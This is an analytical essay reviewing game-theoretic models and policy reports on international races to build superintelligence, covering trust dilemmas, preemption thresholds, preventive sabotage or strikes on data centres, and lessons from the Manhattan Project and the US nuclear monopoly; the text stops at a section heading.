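*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the usual reasons for racing to superintelligence are also reasons not to race. It assumes, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give its first builder a decisive strategic advantage and that states care most about their own survival.

If a system could defeat every army, losing control of it would threaten the state that built it as much as anyone else. A decisive advantage would probably require a sudden jump in capability, since rivals could keep up with gradual progress. A sudden jump would leave little time to work out how to control the system. Even a controllable system would give the few people in charge of it the means to seize power at home, and a rival might attack before the system was finished. A state that mainly wants to survive should therefore prefer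 that nobody builds superintelligence.

A state with that preference may still build superintelligence, as an example from the same paper shows. Suppose the United States thinks that building it carries a 10% risk of losing control. If it doesn't build, it sees a 20% chance that China will, an outcome it considers as bad as losing control. It builds, because 10% is less than 20%. If it put the chance of China building at 5%, it would hold back. Its decision depends on how far it trusts its rival, which is characteristic of a trust dilemma.

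Katzke and Futerman conclude that even far from perfect verification could make restraint possible. In their example, a state gets 10 from mutual restraint, 2 from racing alone, 1 from mutual racing and 0 from being the only one to hold back. It should therefore hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will. The reasoning is right, but the low threshold depends on payoffs they chose for illustration.

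The assumption that states only want to survive does a lot of the work here. Such a state gains nothing by winning a race that nobody else has entered. Real leaders may also want the wealth, medical advances or dominance that superintelligence could bring. Suppose the status quo is worth 0, winning is worth 1, and a disaster is $n$ times as bad as winning is good. Against a restrained rival, holding back is better if the risk of disaster from racing is above

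$$\frac{1}{1+n}.$$

This threshold is 50% if a disaster is as bad as winning is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. A government that takes extinction seriously could therefore be in a trust dilemma even when the risk is quite low.

This formula doesn't include how bad it would be to lose, because nobody loses if both states hold back. Fear of losing therefore doesn't turn a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma, but it can make the trust dilemma very hard to escape, because each state needs more confidence that its rival will hold back. Suppose that the risk is 20%, that a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and that each state has an even chance of winning if both race. If losing is as bad as winning is good, a state should hold back once it is 44% confident that its rival will. If losing is as bad as a disaster, it needs to be 80% confident.

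### How a prisoner's dilemma becomes a trust dilemma

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach the same conclusion by starting with the payoffs that advocates of racing assume and revising them in three steps.

| Argument | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone | Resulting game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Racing is more dangerous than its advocates admit | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
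| Winning may not bring a decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | On the border |
| Cooperation has benefits of its own | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Trust dilemma |

The argument about danger is that several catastrophes are possible, and technical work on making AI follow its developers' intentions addresses only some of them. It doesn't stop a government from misusing an obedient system, for example, or a rival from starting a war. Racing also makes safety research less useful, because a test that reveals a dangerous system does little good if the developer won't stop for fear of losing the race.

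One of their reasons for doubting that the leader would gain a decisive advantage is that an intelligence explosion, which is supposed to give the leader a huge lead, also makes it harder for the leader to control its own systems. A state that has lost control of its AI has no strategic advantage, so the leader is least likely to be able to use a large lead if it takes the fastest routes to one.

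The danger of racing leaves the game unchanged in the table's second row because Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum subtract a point only where both states race. A state that races alone would run many of the same risks, so its payoff should fall too. Subtracting one point there would put the game on the border of a trust dilemma, even without doubts about a decisive advantage. Their last step, which adds the benefits of cooperation, is weaker because it assumes that the states can agree on joint safety work and common rules as well as on holding back. The danger of racing is therefore a better reason to expect a trust dilemma than the benefits of cooperation are.

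They take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race. They think that no rival is certain to race, and that a state that races makes its rival more likely to do the same.

### The suicide region

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) starts from the case they set aside, in which the race is well under way and each state expects the other to deploy AGI if it doesn't. In this kind of race, called a preemption race, each player moves early for fear that the other will move first.

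Let $V$ be the value of AGI, $I$ the cost of deploying it, and $p$ the chance that the system is safe. If it isn't safe, each state suffers a loss of $D$. The state that comes second gets a share $S$ of the value, which is below one half. The payoffs are

$$\text{Leading: } (1-S)pV-(1-p)D-I$$

$$\text{Following: } SpV-(1-p)D$$

Both payoffs include the expected loss from disaster, $(1-p)D$, because a disaster would hurt both states equally. When a state compares leading with following, this term cancels out. The state prefers to lead once $V$ passes the preemption threshold,

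$$V_P=\frac{I}{(1-2S)p}.$$

Tan calls this the cancellation effect. A state that had no rival to worry about would compare deploying with not deploying, and would go ahead only once $V$ passed the survival threshold,

$$V_S=\frac{I+(1-p)D}{(1-S)p}.$$

Between the two thresholds is the "suicide region", in which a state deploys even though it expects to end up worse off than if nobody had. If deploying costs 10, the system has an 80% chance of being safe and the winner takes everything, the thresholds are:

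| Cost of disaster to each state | Preemption threshold | Survival threshold | Width of the suicide region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 25 |
| 1,000 | 12.5 | 262.5 | 250 |

A disaster ten times as bad makes the region ten times as wide, because it raises the survival threshold and leaves the preemption threshold where it was. (Tan's Proposition 3 subtracts the thresholds in the wrong order. The width that grows is survival minus preemption.)

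Suppose AGI is worth 30 and a disaster would cost 100. Deploying is worth 24 − 20 − 10 = −6, and waiting while the rival deploys is worth −20, so the state deploys. It expects to lose 6, although both states would be at zero if neither deployed.

Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a state that refrains from striking first can expect to survive, so a more destructive war makes striking first less attractive. A state that refrains from deploying AGI is still exposed to its rival's mistakes. A Lowy Institute article on the same argument concludes that relying on deterrence would be a delusion. Tan also predicts that a "warning shot" (a limited AI disaster) would not slow the race by itself. It might convince governments that $D$ is larger than they thought, but $D$ doesn't affect the preemption threshold.

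*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar result in a model of competing companies. Above a critical market size, the companies race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them.

Tan's formulas understate the pressure to deploy in one respect. The paper describes coming second as a loss of sovereignty, but when $S$ is 0 the loser gets the same payoff as if nobody had deployed AGI. Adding a penalty for losing would lower the preemption threshold and widen the region.

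Tan suggests closing the region by sharing the prize or by making whoever deploys an unsafe system pay. With a disaster cost of 100, guaranteeing the loser 40% of the value would raise the preemption threshold from 12.5 to 62.5, the point at which deploying is worthwhile for the two states combined. Making the deployer liable for twice the disaster cost would have the same effect, though Tan accepts that nobody could pay that much. Sharing seems more practical between states, but it has a commitment problem, because a winner with a decisive strategic advantage could keep everything and a rival that foresaw this would not be reassured.

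### The saviour premium

A state may also think that it is more careful than its rival. Let $p_s$ be its own chance of building a safe system and $p_r$ its estimate of the rival's. If the winner takes everything, the advantage of leading over following becomes

$$p_sV-I+(p_s-p_r)D.$$

Tan calls the last term the saviour premium, the extra value a state sees in deploying first because it expects its rival to be more dangerous. The cost of disaster no longer cancels out, so a state that considers itself safer has more reason to hurry when a disaster would cost more. Suppose the state gives itself an 80% chance of safety and its rival 70%, with a deployment cost of 10 as before. Its preemption threshold is 6.25 if a disaster would cost 50, and zero if it would cost 100. At 1,000, it would deploy even a system with negative value to keep its rival from deploying first.

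Tan sees this reasoning in the public statements of Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who run the rival companies Anthropic, xAI and OpenAI. They can't all be right that their own company is safest. Two governments could make the same mistake about each other, and each would then hurry to protect the world from the other.

The premium can also be negative. If the loss from a disaster is set at 100, a state that gave itself a 70% chance of safety and its rival 80% would have a threshold of about 29, compared with about 14 if it thought the rival no safer than itself. A leader that really is more careful can therefore reduce its own reason to rush by making its rival's systems safer, for example by sharing methods for detecting sabotage. The earlier warning about partial safety advances still applies, because a rival with better methods may deploy a more powerful system.

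### When the cost of disaster counts again

The cancellation is exact only if both states are equally likely to build a safe system and the rival is certain to deploy if the state waits. In Tan's equations, safety improves with time, but the preemption threshold leaves out the possibility that both states wait and benefit from the added safety.

Suppose instead that a state thinks its rival might wait if it does, leaving both at zero. The table gives the minimum value of AGI at which the state would deploy, with the other numbers as before.

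| Chance that the rival deploys if the state waits | Threshold if disaster costs 100 | Threshold if disaster costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 90% | 15 | 37.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 137.5 |
| 0% | 37.5 | 262.5 |

Even a 10% chance that both states will wait triples the threshold when a disaster would mean a loss of 1,000. The size of the disaster therefore matters a great deal unless a state is almost sure that its rival is about to deploy. So the suicide region describes the last days of a close race well, but it poorly describes the years before, when neither state has a system to deploy.

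Tan accepts part of this. If a state could verify that its rival couldn't deploy for a long time, it would go back to weighing the full harm of a disaster. But the same monitoring could set off a sprint at the end, when a laggard sees that the leader is nearly ready and deploys an unsafe system to avoid losing. That depends on how far apart the states are, since a laggard with nothing worth deploying can't sprint.

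### Four strategic worlds

Tan studies a race that has already begun, whereas the other models allow states to stay out of one. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) covers both situations in a single model. A state can pause, which means continuing to work on superintelligence slowly but completely safely, or race, which is faster but carries a 15% risk of disaster if it wins. A paused state may still win.

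A safe win is worth 1, a disaster is worth $-C$ to both states, and losing to a safe rival is worth $1-W$, where $W$ is the winner's advantage. There are four possible results:

| World | Stable outcome | What drives it |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Disaster would cost more than racing could gain |
| Trust | Both pause, or both race | Each state prefers a mutual pause but fears being the only one to pause |
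| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races | The laggard sees a chance to overtake a careful leader |
| Preemption | Both race | Each fears the rival's victory more than a disaster |

For two states that are level, the formulas in the paper's appendix give the following thresholds for $C$:

| Situation | Mutual pause is stable above | Pausing is best even if the rival races above |
|---|---|---|
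| Winner takes all, low uncertainty | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| Winner takes all, higher uncertainty | 0.76 | 2.16 |
| Loser still gets 0.3, low uncertainty | 0.81 | 5.91 |

In the first row, two states that are level are in the Preemption world if $C$ is below 1.59, the Trust world if it is between 1.59 and 8.86, and Safe Harmony if it is higher. A $C$ of 1.59 means that the gap between losing and a disaster is about one and a half times the gap between winning and losing. A leader who thinks defeat is as bad as extinction would put $C$ at 0 and race, while one who thinks extinction is several times worse than defeat would accept a mutual pause.

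Uncertainty helps because it gives a careful state a better chance of winning. In the paper's equations, it measures how much luck affects who wins, so it is the opposite of decisiveness in the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues. The paper describes it as uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence, but one of the states always wins in the equations. A state that pauses alone against an equally capable rival still wins 18% of the time in the first row and 32% in the second. As luck disappears, this chance falls to zero. The state then faces the same risk of disaster whether it joins the race or leaves it to its rival, so the harm from a disaster cancels out, as it does in Tan's model. The models differ on lone restraint mainly because they differ on whether a careful state can still win.

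A lead makes the game less symmetrical. If the leader is ahead by 0.2, on the scale where complete safety sets a racing state back by 0.15, the laggard has a 12% chance of winning when both pause. It can raise this to 38% by racing while the leader pauses. In a winner-takes-all contest with low uncertainty, this produces Subversion when $C$ is between about 1.4 and 3.6. When $C$ is higher, a mutual pause is the only stable outcome. So a pause can be easier to sustain when one state has a clear lead than when the two are level, provided that the laggard fears a disaster enough.

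Roussel and colleagues base their assumed 15% risk on surveys, including one of more than 2,700 AI researchers in which between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of a disaster on this scale. But those researchers were estimating the danger from AI in general, whereas the risk in the model is the extra danger from racing instead of pausing. With low uncertainty and a winner-takes-all contest between evenly matched states, a racing risk of 5% would raise the threshold for a stable mutual pause from 1.59 to 2.93, and a risk of 30% would lower it to 0.58.

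Roussel and colleagues also argue that people increasingly see loss of control as costly, which would move states towards a pause. Their evidence includes a 2023 open letter with more than 30,000 signatures, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's AI safety summit that year, and the government safety institutes that followed. This is good evidence that concern has spread, but it reveals little about how a head of government would compare a disaster with defeat. *The Selfish Moratorium*, a shorter account of the research from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, treats whether the conditions for a moratorium exist today as a separate question.

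### When governments disagree about the danger

The models of Abraham and colleagues and of Roussel and colleagues, like the models of corner-cutting, assume that the two states agree about the risk. States that disagree may be playing different games. Suppose again that a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, so that restraint makes sense only above a 10% risk. Suppose also that one government puts the risk at 20% and the other at 5%. The less worried government races whatever its rival does. The more worried one would keep an agreement if its rival did, but it would rather race than hold back alone, so both race.

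The less worried government therefore decides the outcome, and evidence that persuades only the more worried one doesn't change it. Even if both put the risk at 20%, each has to believe that the other does too. This is why Abraham and colleagues emphasise common knowledge, meaning that each side knows the risk and knows that the other side knows it. Joint testing of a dangerous system might provide this, but private briefings to one government can't.

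This is also a reason to doubt Tan's prediction about warning shots. If each government is certain the other is about to deploy, a limited disaster changes neither side's choice. Earlier in a race, a disaster that both governments saw could raise both estimates above 10%, and each would know the other had seen it. But the disaster could also backfire if each government blamed the other's carelessness, since that would increase the saviour premium on both sides.

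## Why a state might sabotage or attack a rival that is pulling ahead

A state that is losing a race can also try to stop its rival. Sabotage or attack is preventive when it aims to keep a rival from becoming stronger later, rather than to stop an imminent attack. War does great harm to both sides, so two governments should nearly always be able to reach a deal that both prefer to fighting. Political scientists have long tried to explain why they sometimes fail to do so.

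### The commitment problem

James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gave two main reasons why states might fight instead of making a deal. They may misjudge each other, because each has an incentive to exaggerate its strength and resolve. Or they may understand each other but expect any deal to collapse because one of them will soon be strong enough to break it, which is known as the commitment problem. Robert Powell showed in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that a large, fast shift of power can cause a war in this second way even when neither side is hiding anything.

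Suppose a laggard's prospects are worth 0.5 now and would be worth 0.1 after its rival made a breakthrough in AI. War would cost the laggard 0.3 and would certainly prevent the breakthrough, so attacking is worth 0.2. If the laggard waits, and the chance of a breakthrough is $p$, its prospects are worth $0.5-0.4p$. Attacking is better when

$$0.5-0.3 > 0.5-0.4p, \quad\text{which means}\quad p > \frac{0.3}{0.4} = 75\%.$$

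If war lowered the laggard's payoff by 0.45, attacking would be worth only 0.05 to it. That is less than it would have after a breakthrough, so it would never attack.

The rival also wants to avoid a war, and it could promise to share the gains so that the laggard ended up with 0.4 instead of 0.1. The laggard would not attack if it believed the promise, but it knows that the rival would have no need to keep its word after the breakthrough.

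The laggard has more reason to attack if its prospects will fall suddenly. If they fell in eight steps of 0.05, a war after the first step would be worth 0.15 to the laggard instead of 0.2. It would lose little by waiting, and the rival could make up the difference with a small concession, then do the same at the next step. If the whole fall came at once, the laggard would have no later chance to fight on tolerable terms, and no small concession would make up for that. An intelligence explosion could cause such a sudden fall.

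### What makes an attack more likely

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025) identify four variables that push states towards a preventive attack or away from one. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes the list in his newsletter (Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*). The example above can show how much each variable matters.

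The first factor is the expected shift in power. Burdette and Demelash think an attack is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they expect the change to be fast and the first state's advantage to last. If the laggard in the example expected to lose only 0.25 after a breakthrough, it would never fight a war in which it would lose 0.3.

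The attack's chance of success also matters. If the attack had only an 80% chance of preventing the breakthrough, the laggard would need to believe a breakthrough was at least 94% likely before attacking. If the attack had less than a 75% chance of working, it would not be worthwhile even if the breakthrough were otherwise certain.

The third variable is the harm an attacker would suffer from its own attack. Between nuclear powers, most of the expected harm comes from escalation. Suppose the attacker would lose 0.15 from a conventional strike and a further 1 from a nuclear war, which would leave it much worse off than losing the race would.

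| Chance that the strike leads to nuclear war | Expected cost of attacking | Chance of a breakthrough above which the laggard attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.20 | 50% |
| 15% | 0.30 | 75% |
| 20% | 0.35 | 88% |
| 30% | 0.45 | Never attacks |

Even a fairly unlikely nuclear retaliation can therefore prevent an attack, and in this example a 25% chance is enough. But the expected loss from covert sabotage is much smaller. If sabotage led to a loss of 0.02 and a 10% chance of a war that added a loss of 0.3, the expected loss would be 0.05. A laggard would then try sabotage if the chance of a breakthrough was above 12.5% and the sabotage was sure to work, or above 25% if it worked half the time.

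The last variable is whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. Conflict here includes a stronger rival making excessive demands without fighting. A state that expects to fight anyway has less to gain by waiting. If the laggard in the first example saw a 50% chance of an equally damaging war later, it would attack now if the chance of a breakthrough were above 37.5%.

In RAND's *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, Burdette and Demelash judge that the probability of war is low. They think a preventive attack is more likely to come from a state that wants to preserve a monopoly on AGI than from one that wants to prevent a monopoly.

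A state that already has AGI may be more willing to attack than a laggard, possibly because it knows what the technology can do and may be able to attack with smaller losses. If it valued its prospects at 0.9 with a monopoly and 0.5 without one, and a war to keep the monopoly lowered their value by 0.2, it would attack whenever it saw more than a 50% chance that the rival was about to catch up. A laggard has to guess what AGI will do, and its opponent may already be stronger.

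The low estimate seems right for open war between the United States and China, mainly because both have nuclear weapons, but it is less reassuring about sabotage. The estimate dates from May 2025, and the faster progress since then makes it easier for a leader to believe that a large, sudden shift is coming.

Clark points out that informing leaders about how powerful AI might become could make an attack more likely. That seems a poor reason not to tell them, since they would probably find out anyway and have less time to think about what to do.

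### The fear of being trampled

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, study what the United States could do to reassure countries that fear its lead. They use "trampling" for the worst case, in which the United States uses a decisive strategic advantage to threaten another country's survival. They think it's far from clear that AI could provide such an advantage, but a government that feared this advantage enough might risk even nuclear escalation to prevent it.

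A government has to believe three things before this fear justifies an attack: that AI can provide a decisive advantage, that America is on track to get it, and that America would then use it to trample others. Even a government that was 90% sure of each, assuming the earlier ones were true, would put the chance of being trampled at only 73%, just below the 75% needed to justify the war in the first example. For the reliable sabotage, which carried a loss of 0.05, slightly more than 50% confidence in each would be enough.

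Reassurance therefore doesn't have to be perfect to prevent a war. But Patell and Guest find that most of the usual ways of showing good intentions work badly. In their model, America sends a signal, its rival decides whether to attack, and America then gets its advantage and decides whether to use it. Spending money to show goodwill fails because an aggressive America would spend it too. An aggressive America plans to dominate later, so it has even more to gain from avoiding an early war than a restrained America does.

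A public promise works only if breaking it would cost America more than it would gain from dominance. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other countries would have lost most of their power to retaliate. Intentions can also change, either because new leaders take over or because the old ones become more ambitious once they have the power. Let $V_B$ be the rival's loss from being trampled, $c$ the cost of war and $p$ the chance that a restrained America turns aggressive. The rival holds back only if

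$$p \le \frac{c}{V_B}.$$

With a war cost of 0.3 and a loss of 0.4, the limit is again 75%. If America's advantage were so complete that the rival stood to lose 3, the limit would be 10%, and a single change of president might be enough to exceed it.

America could instead put something valuable at risk. Patell and Guest suggest keeping many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and using them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy them if America broke its word. But the chips might be worth little compared with what dominance would bring. America could also try to build AI systems that refuse to help violate anyone's rights. Rivals would then have to verify that the systems did refuse, that their successors would too, and that there were no secret systems without the restriction, which nobody knows how to do reliably.

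Patell and Guest conclude that reassuring a rival would be very difficult if it were certain of all three beliefs, but more feasible if it had realistic doubts. But a government's doubts may not depend on what Washington itself is doing. Patell and Guest cite research finding that Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power.

*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, starts from the premise that China expects near-total disempowerment if America alone develops superintelligence (ASI). It adds that the gap between the two countries matters, not any particular threshold, so China would have less to fear if its own systems stayed nearly as good. But in a RAND essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr (2026) writes that most reports agree that Chinese experts see a gradual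 competition and no approaching moment of profound disadvantage. If so, China has little reason to attack now, but it could change its mind quickly if one country's systems suddenly pulled away.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues draw a very different conclusion from the same danger. They argue that if states can't trust a rival with superintelligence, the threat of sabotage could keep any of them from racing to build it alone. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other could destroy it in return.

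A state would begin by spying on a rival's project. If the project looked like a bid for dominance, the state could covertly disrupt the training of its AI systems. If that failed, it could escalate to open cyberattacks on the data centres or their power supply, then physical strikes on the data centres, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think sabotage is easy enough that the leading states are already in this position, whether or not anyone adopts it as a policy.

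For the threat to work, a state must be able to see a dangerous project in time and disrupt it reliably. Both sides also need to know which projects would provoke an attack, and the attack must not lead to a general war. To help meet these conditions, Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states agree on what counts as a destabilising project, spell out how they would respond to one, build data centres far from cities so that a strike would kill fewer people, and open their projects to some inspection.

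Under MAIM, the leader mainly risks losing the gains from a sprint to superintelligence, so the threat has to be much more reliable than in nuclear deterrence. Suppose the leader's prospects are worth 0.5 at a measured pace, 0.9 if it sprints, and 0.45 if it sprints and its rival sabotages the project. It will sprint unless it thinks sabotage is at least 89% likely to succeed, because a failed sprint leaves it only slightly worse off than a measured pace would. If the rival could instead respond with a nuclear attack that left the leader at −0.5, a 29% chance of attack would be enough to deter it.

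### The case against relying on sabotage

Mazarr and two RAND colleagues, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, criticised MAIM soon after it appeared, and Mazarr repeats their objections in his essay. They doubt that large-scale attacks are a credible threat, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Fewer strikes might be enough if a project depended on a handful of data centres. But destroying the data centre where a finished model was trained would not necessarily stop its owner from using it, because copies can be stored elsewhere.

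They also doubt that intelligence on a rival's progress would be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. An acceleration would make a rival's progress much harder to judge. In the earlier calculation based on figures from Chan and colleagues, software quality doubles nine times in 17 months. At the start, a two-month-old intelligence report would be out of date by less than half a doubling. By the end, it would be out of date by three doublings, and so would understate the quality of the rival's software by a factor of eight.

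An attack would delay a rival most early in the acceleration, when the evidence that it's needed is weakest. A state that lost half its chips would have to double the efficiency of its software to run as many AI researchers as before. By the same figures, the remaining half would take about a year to do this at the start of the acceleration, and about a month after nine doublings. (Both estimates assume that the state couldn't replace the chips, and that a smaller workforce slows research as much as the estimates of *r* imply.) Waiting for better evidence also gives the rival a chance to finish a system that can block the attack, which is another of Mazarr's objections.

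Experts disagree about whether a longer period of uncertainty would be worse. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is a long stretch before AGI in which states misread each other, so faster and more open progress might be safer. In another chapter, Miles Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger because it leads developers to cut corners. Openness would help states see what their rivals are doing, but a race gives them strong reasons to hide their work, so it seems unwise to count on progress being both fast and open.

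Mazarr's most serious objection is that MAIM would create a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watched the other obsessively and might start a war over ambiguous signs. MAD was stable because each side could retaliate after being hit, so neither had to strike first, but MAIM would require both to be ready to do so. Rendall and colleagues add that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that covert cyberattacks had already compromised its forces, so both sides would expect to win. They also suggest that a nuclear power that was losing ground might hand its launch decisions to machines, for which the Soviet Union's semi-automatic "dead hand" system is a precedent.

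Separating covert sabotage from open attack helps reconcile the objections about credibility and hair triggers, which seem to conflict because no state would need a hair trigger against a threat it didn't believe. Sabotage requires little enough of a state to be a believable threat, but it may delay a rival too briefly to deter anyone. The rival might still respond with force, or mistake an accident for an attack.

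Hendrycks and Adam Khoja have since replied to critics. Patell and Guest quote their claim that "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI against them" and object that it ignores ways of building trust. If the claim is right, states will consider sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it, and agreeing on limits beforehand might make sabotage less dangerous. This is a reasonable defence of MAIM as a description of how states might behave, but it gives less support to MAIM as a strategy, because sabotage would be no more reliable and the warning signs no clearer.

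Mazarr would prefer that the two countries formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while each gathers better intelligence, keeps up in AI and makes its own systems harder to disrupt. He expects superintelligence to arrive in a thousand small and uneven steps, none of which would give one country absolute dominance. His forecast was more plausible in February, when he wrote it, than it is now. A doubling in one company's pace of progress is still compatible with many small steps, but if *r* is well above 1, the later steps could come too close together for anyone to respond to each in turn.

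Making AI projects harder to attack is useful on either view. In his chapter of the same volume as Kreps and Brundage, Mueller divides the ways to avert an attack into making it likely to fail, threatening to retaliate, and offering the rival something it would lose by attacking. Threatening to retaliate works badly against sabotage because the victim may not know who did it. Burdette and Demelash recommend dispersed, well-protected data centres with spare capacity, so that an attacker can't stop a project by hitting a few sites. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, base their strategy on resilience rather than on winning the race or slowing it down. But hidden and dispersed data centres are also harder for a rival to monitor, so a state that protects itself this way may look as if it is preparing to race ahead.

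### Planning for strikes on data centres

By August 2026, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a mainstream Washington think tank, was openly discussing strikes. Jacob Stokes, who worked on national security in the Obama administration, wrote its report *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), which divides the race into four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is about to achieve it, one has it, and both have it.

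Stokes considers what America should do if a surprise breakthrough put China on the verge of getting there first. He wants the government to assess options including diplomacy, espionage, cyberattacks and military strikes on the data centres that train and run the Chinese system, possibly before it is finished. *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, an article on the French technology site Developpez, quotes him as calling strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war.

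His formal recommendations are milder than headlines such as *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) suggest. He asks the government to run an exercise on when and how it would act to stop China from getting AGI, and to prepare to copy or steal the technology if China gets it first. At an event in September, he said that agencies should work out what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures. This is sensible, because a government that has never considered what evidence it would need is more likely to act on bad evidence in a crisis.

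But the report also contains a good argument against strikes. Stokes writes that building AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a country would still have to turn it into wealth, military power and influence, and might fail. If so, a country that came second would lose less and would have time to catch up or steal the technology. A war with a nuclear power would then be very hard to justify, even if China's breakthrough were certain.

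Talking about strikes may also affect how likely they are. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington watchdog, said that hitting data centres for what they might do in future would be "the height of recklessness". The Chinese portal 中华网 repeated this judgement in the headline of *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), which told readers that an American think tank had proposed attacking China's data centres. One think tank's report is weak evidence of what the American government intends. But a Chinese official who already suspected that conflict was inevitable could reasonably become a little more confident of it, and would then have more reason to disperse China's data centres and prepare to strike first.

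## What earlier races between states show

The formal models use invented numbers, so historical cases are needed to see how real governments behaved. There are only a handful of these cases, and most involve nuclear weapons. They are most useful for testing particular claims, for example that a state would risk everyone's lives to win, or that it would attack to keep a monopoly.

### The Manhattan Project

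In the summer of 1942, the physicist Edward Teller noticed that an atomic bomb might be hot enough to start a self-sustaining reaction in the air or the sea. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) recounts that Robert Oppenheimer told his superior, Arthur Compton, who thought it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. The scientists immediately did more calculations, which convinced them that Teller's assumptions had been much too pessimistic. Three of them explained in a 1946 report, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, that the heated air would always lose more energy as radiation than it gained from the reactions.

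The scientists took the danger seriously, checked it three years before the first test and lost little time by doing so. This case is therefore poor evidence that governments will knowingly risk human extinction.

Ord is more critical of how they checked. Secrecy ruled out any outside review, and the people doing the calculations wanted the bomb to work. In 1954, scientists at the same laboratory predicted that a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo would yield 5 megatons. It yielded three times as much because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute to the explosion. Ord thinks the chance of a major error in the ignition calculation should have been below 1%, and doubts that it was. A calculation with a 1% chance of being wrong gives little assurance that the risk was below Compton's limit of three in a million.

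Scientists on the American bomb project hurried because they feared Germany would get the bomb first. But Germany had decided against a large bomb programme in June 1942, mainly because it would have taken too long to affect the war. *Are you really in a race?* (Belfield, 2022) concludes that the Americans had no rival in the race and may have brought nuclear weapons forward by a decade. Ord thinks racing was reasonable given what people knew. German scientists had discovered fission, and Germany spent more on its V-2 rocket than America spent on the bomb.

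Ord seems right about the decision to start, but the evidence later changed. In late 1944, American investigators found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a scientist on the project, left as a result, but almost everyone else carried on. They still had a reason to continue. *The Trinity High Explosive Implosion System* (2021) describes the project's goal as a weapon powerful enough to end the war, and Japan was still fighting. But nobody had decided in advance what evidence about Germany would make them stop.

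The case also fits the finding by Emery-Xu and colleagues that openness can either calm a race or speed it up. In 1943, American scientists began theoretical work on radioactive poisons in case Germany was making them, because they didn't know how far Germany had got. Better information would have made this work unnecessary. But Ord thinks Germany would very likely have expanded its own programme if it had known in 1942 how much progress America was making.

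### Why America didn't attack the Soviet Union

From 1945 to August 1949, only America had nuclear weapons, and its leaders knew their monopoly wouldn't last. Burdette and Demelash think a preventive attack is most likely to come from a state trying to preserve a monopoly, so this period is probably the best historical test of their view.

Some people wanted the United States to use its monopoly on atomic weapons while it lasted. Leslie Groves, the general who ran the Manhattan Project, wrote soon after the war that the country, if it were realistic, would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before it became a threat. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. President Truman never adopted such a policy, and his government's policy paper NSC-68 explicitly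 rejected preventive war in April 1950.

One reason was that America couldn't have won easily. It had only nine bombs in mid-1946, 13 a year later and about 50 in 1948. In May 1949, a military committee under General Hubert Harmon studied a plan to drop 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack could kill 2.7 million people, but would neither force a surrender nor stop the Soviet army from overrunning western Europe. NSC-68 reached a similar conclusion, and added that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant.

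American leaders also thought they had more time. In July 1949, the CIA still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb. The Soviets tested one the following month.

This is some evidence against the idea that a state will attack because its monopoly is about to end. But it's hard to tell how much moral objections mattered, because there were also practical reasons not to attack. A state whose AI could disable a rival's forces with few losses would have only moral objections to hold it back.

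The Soviet Union caught up partly through espionage. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave it detailed information about the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was a close copy. This supports the analysts who expect spies to erode any lead in AI. An intelligence explosion would give spies less time, but a stolen AI model is much easier to use than a stolen bomb design, which still requires a plutonium industry.

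### The bomber and missile gaps

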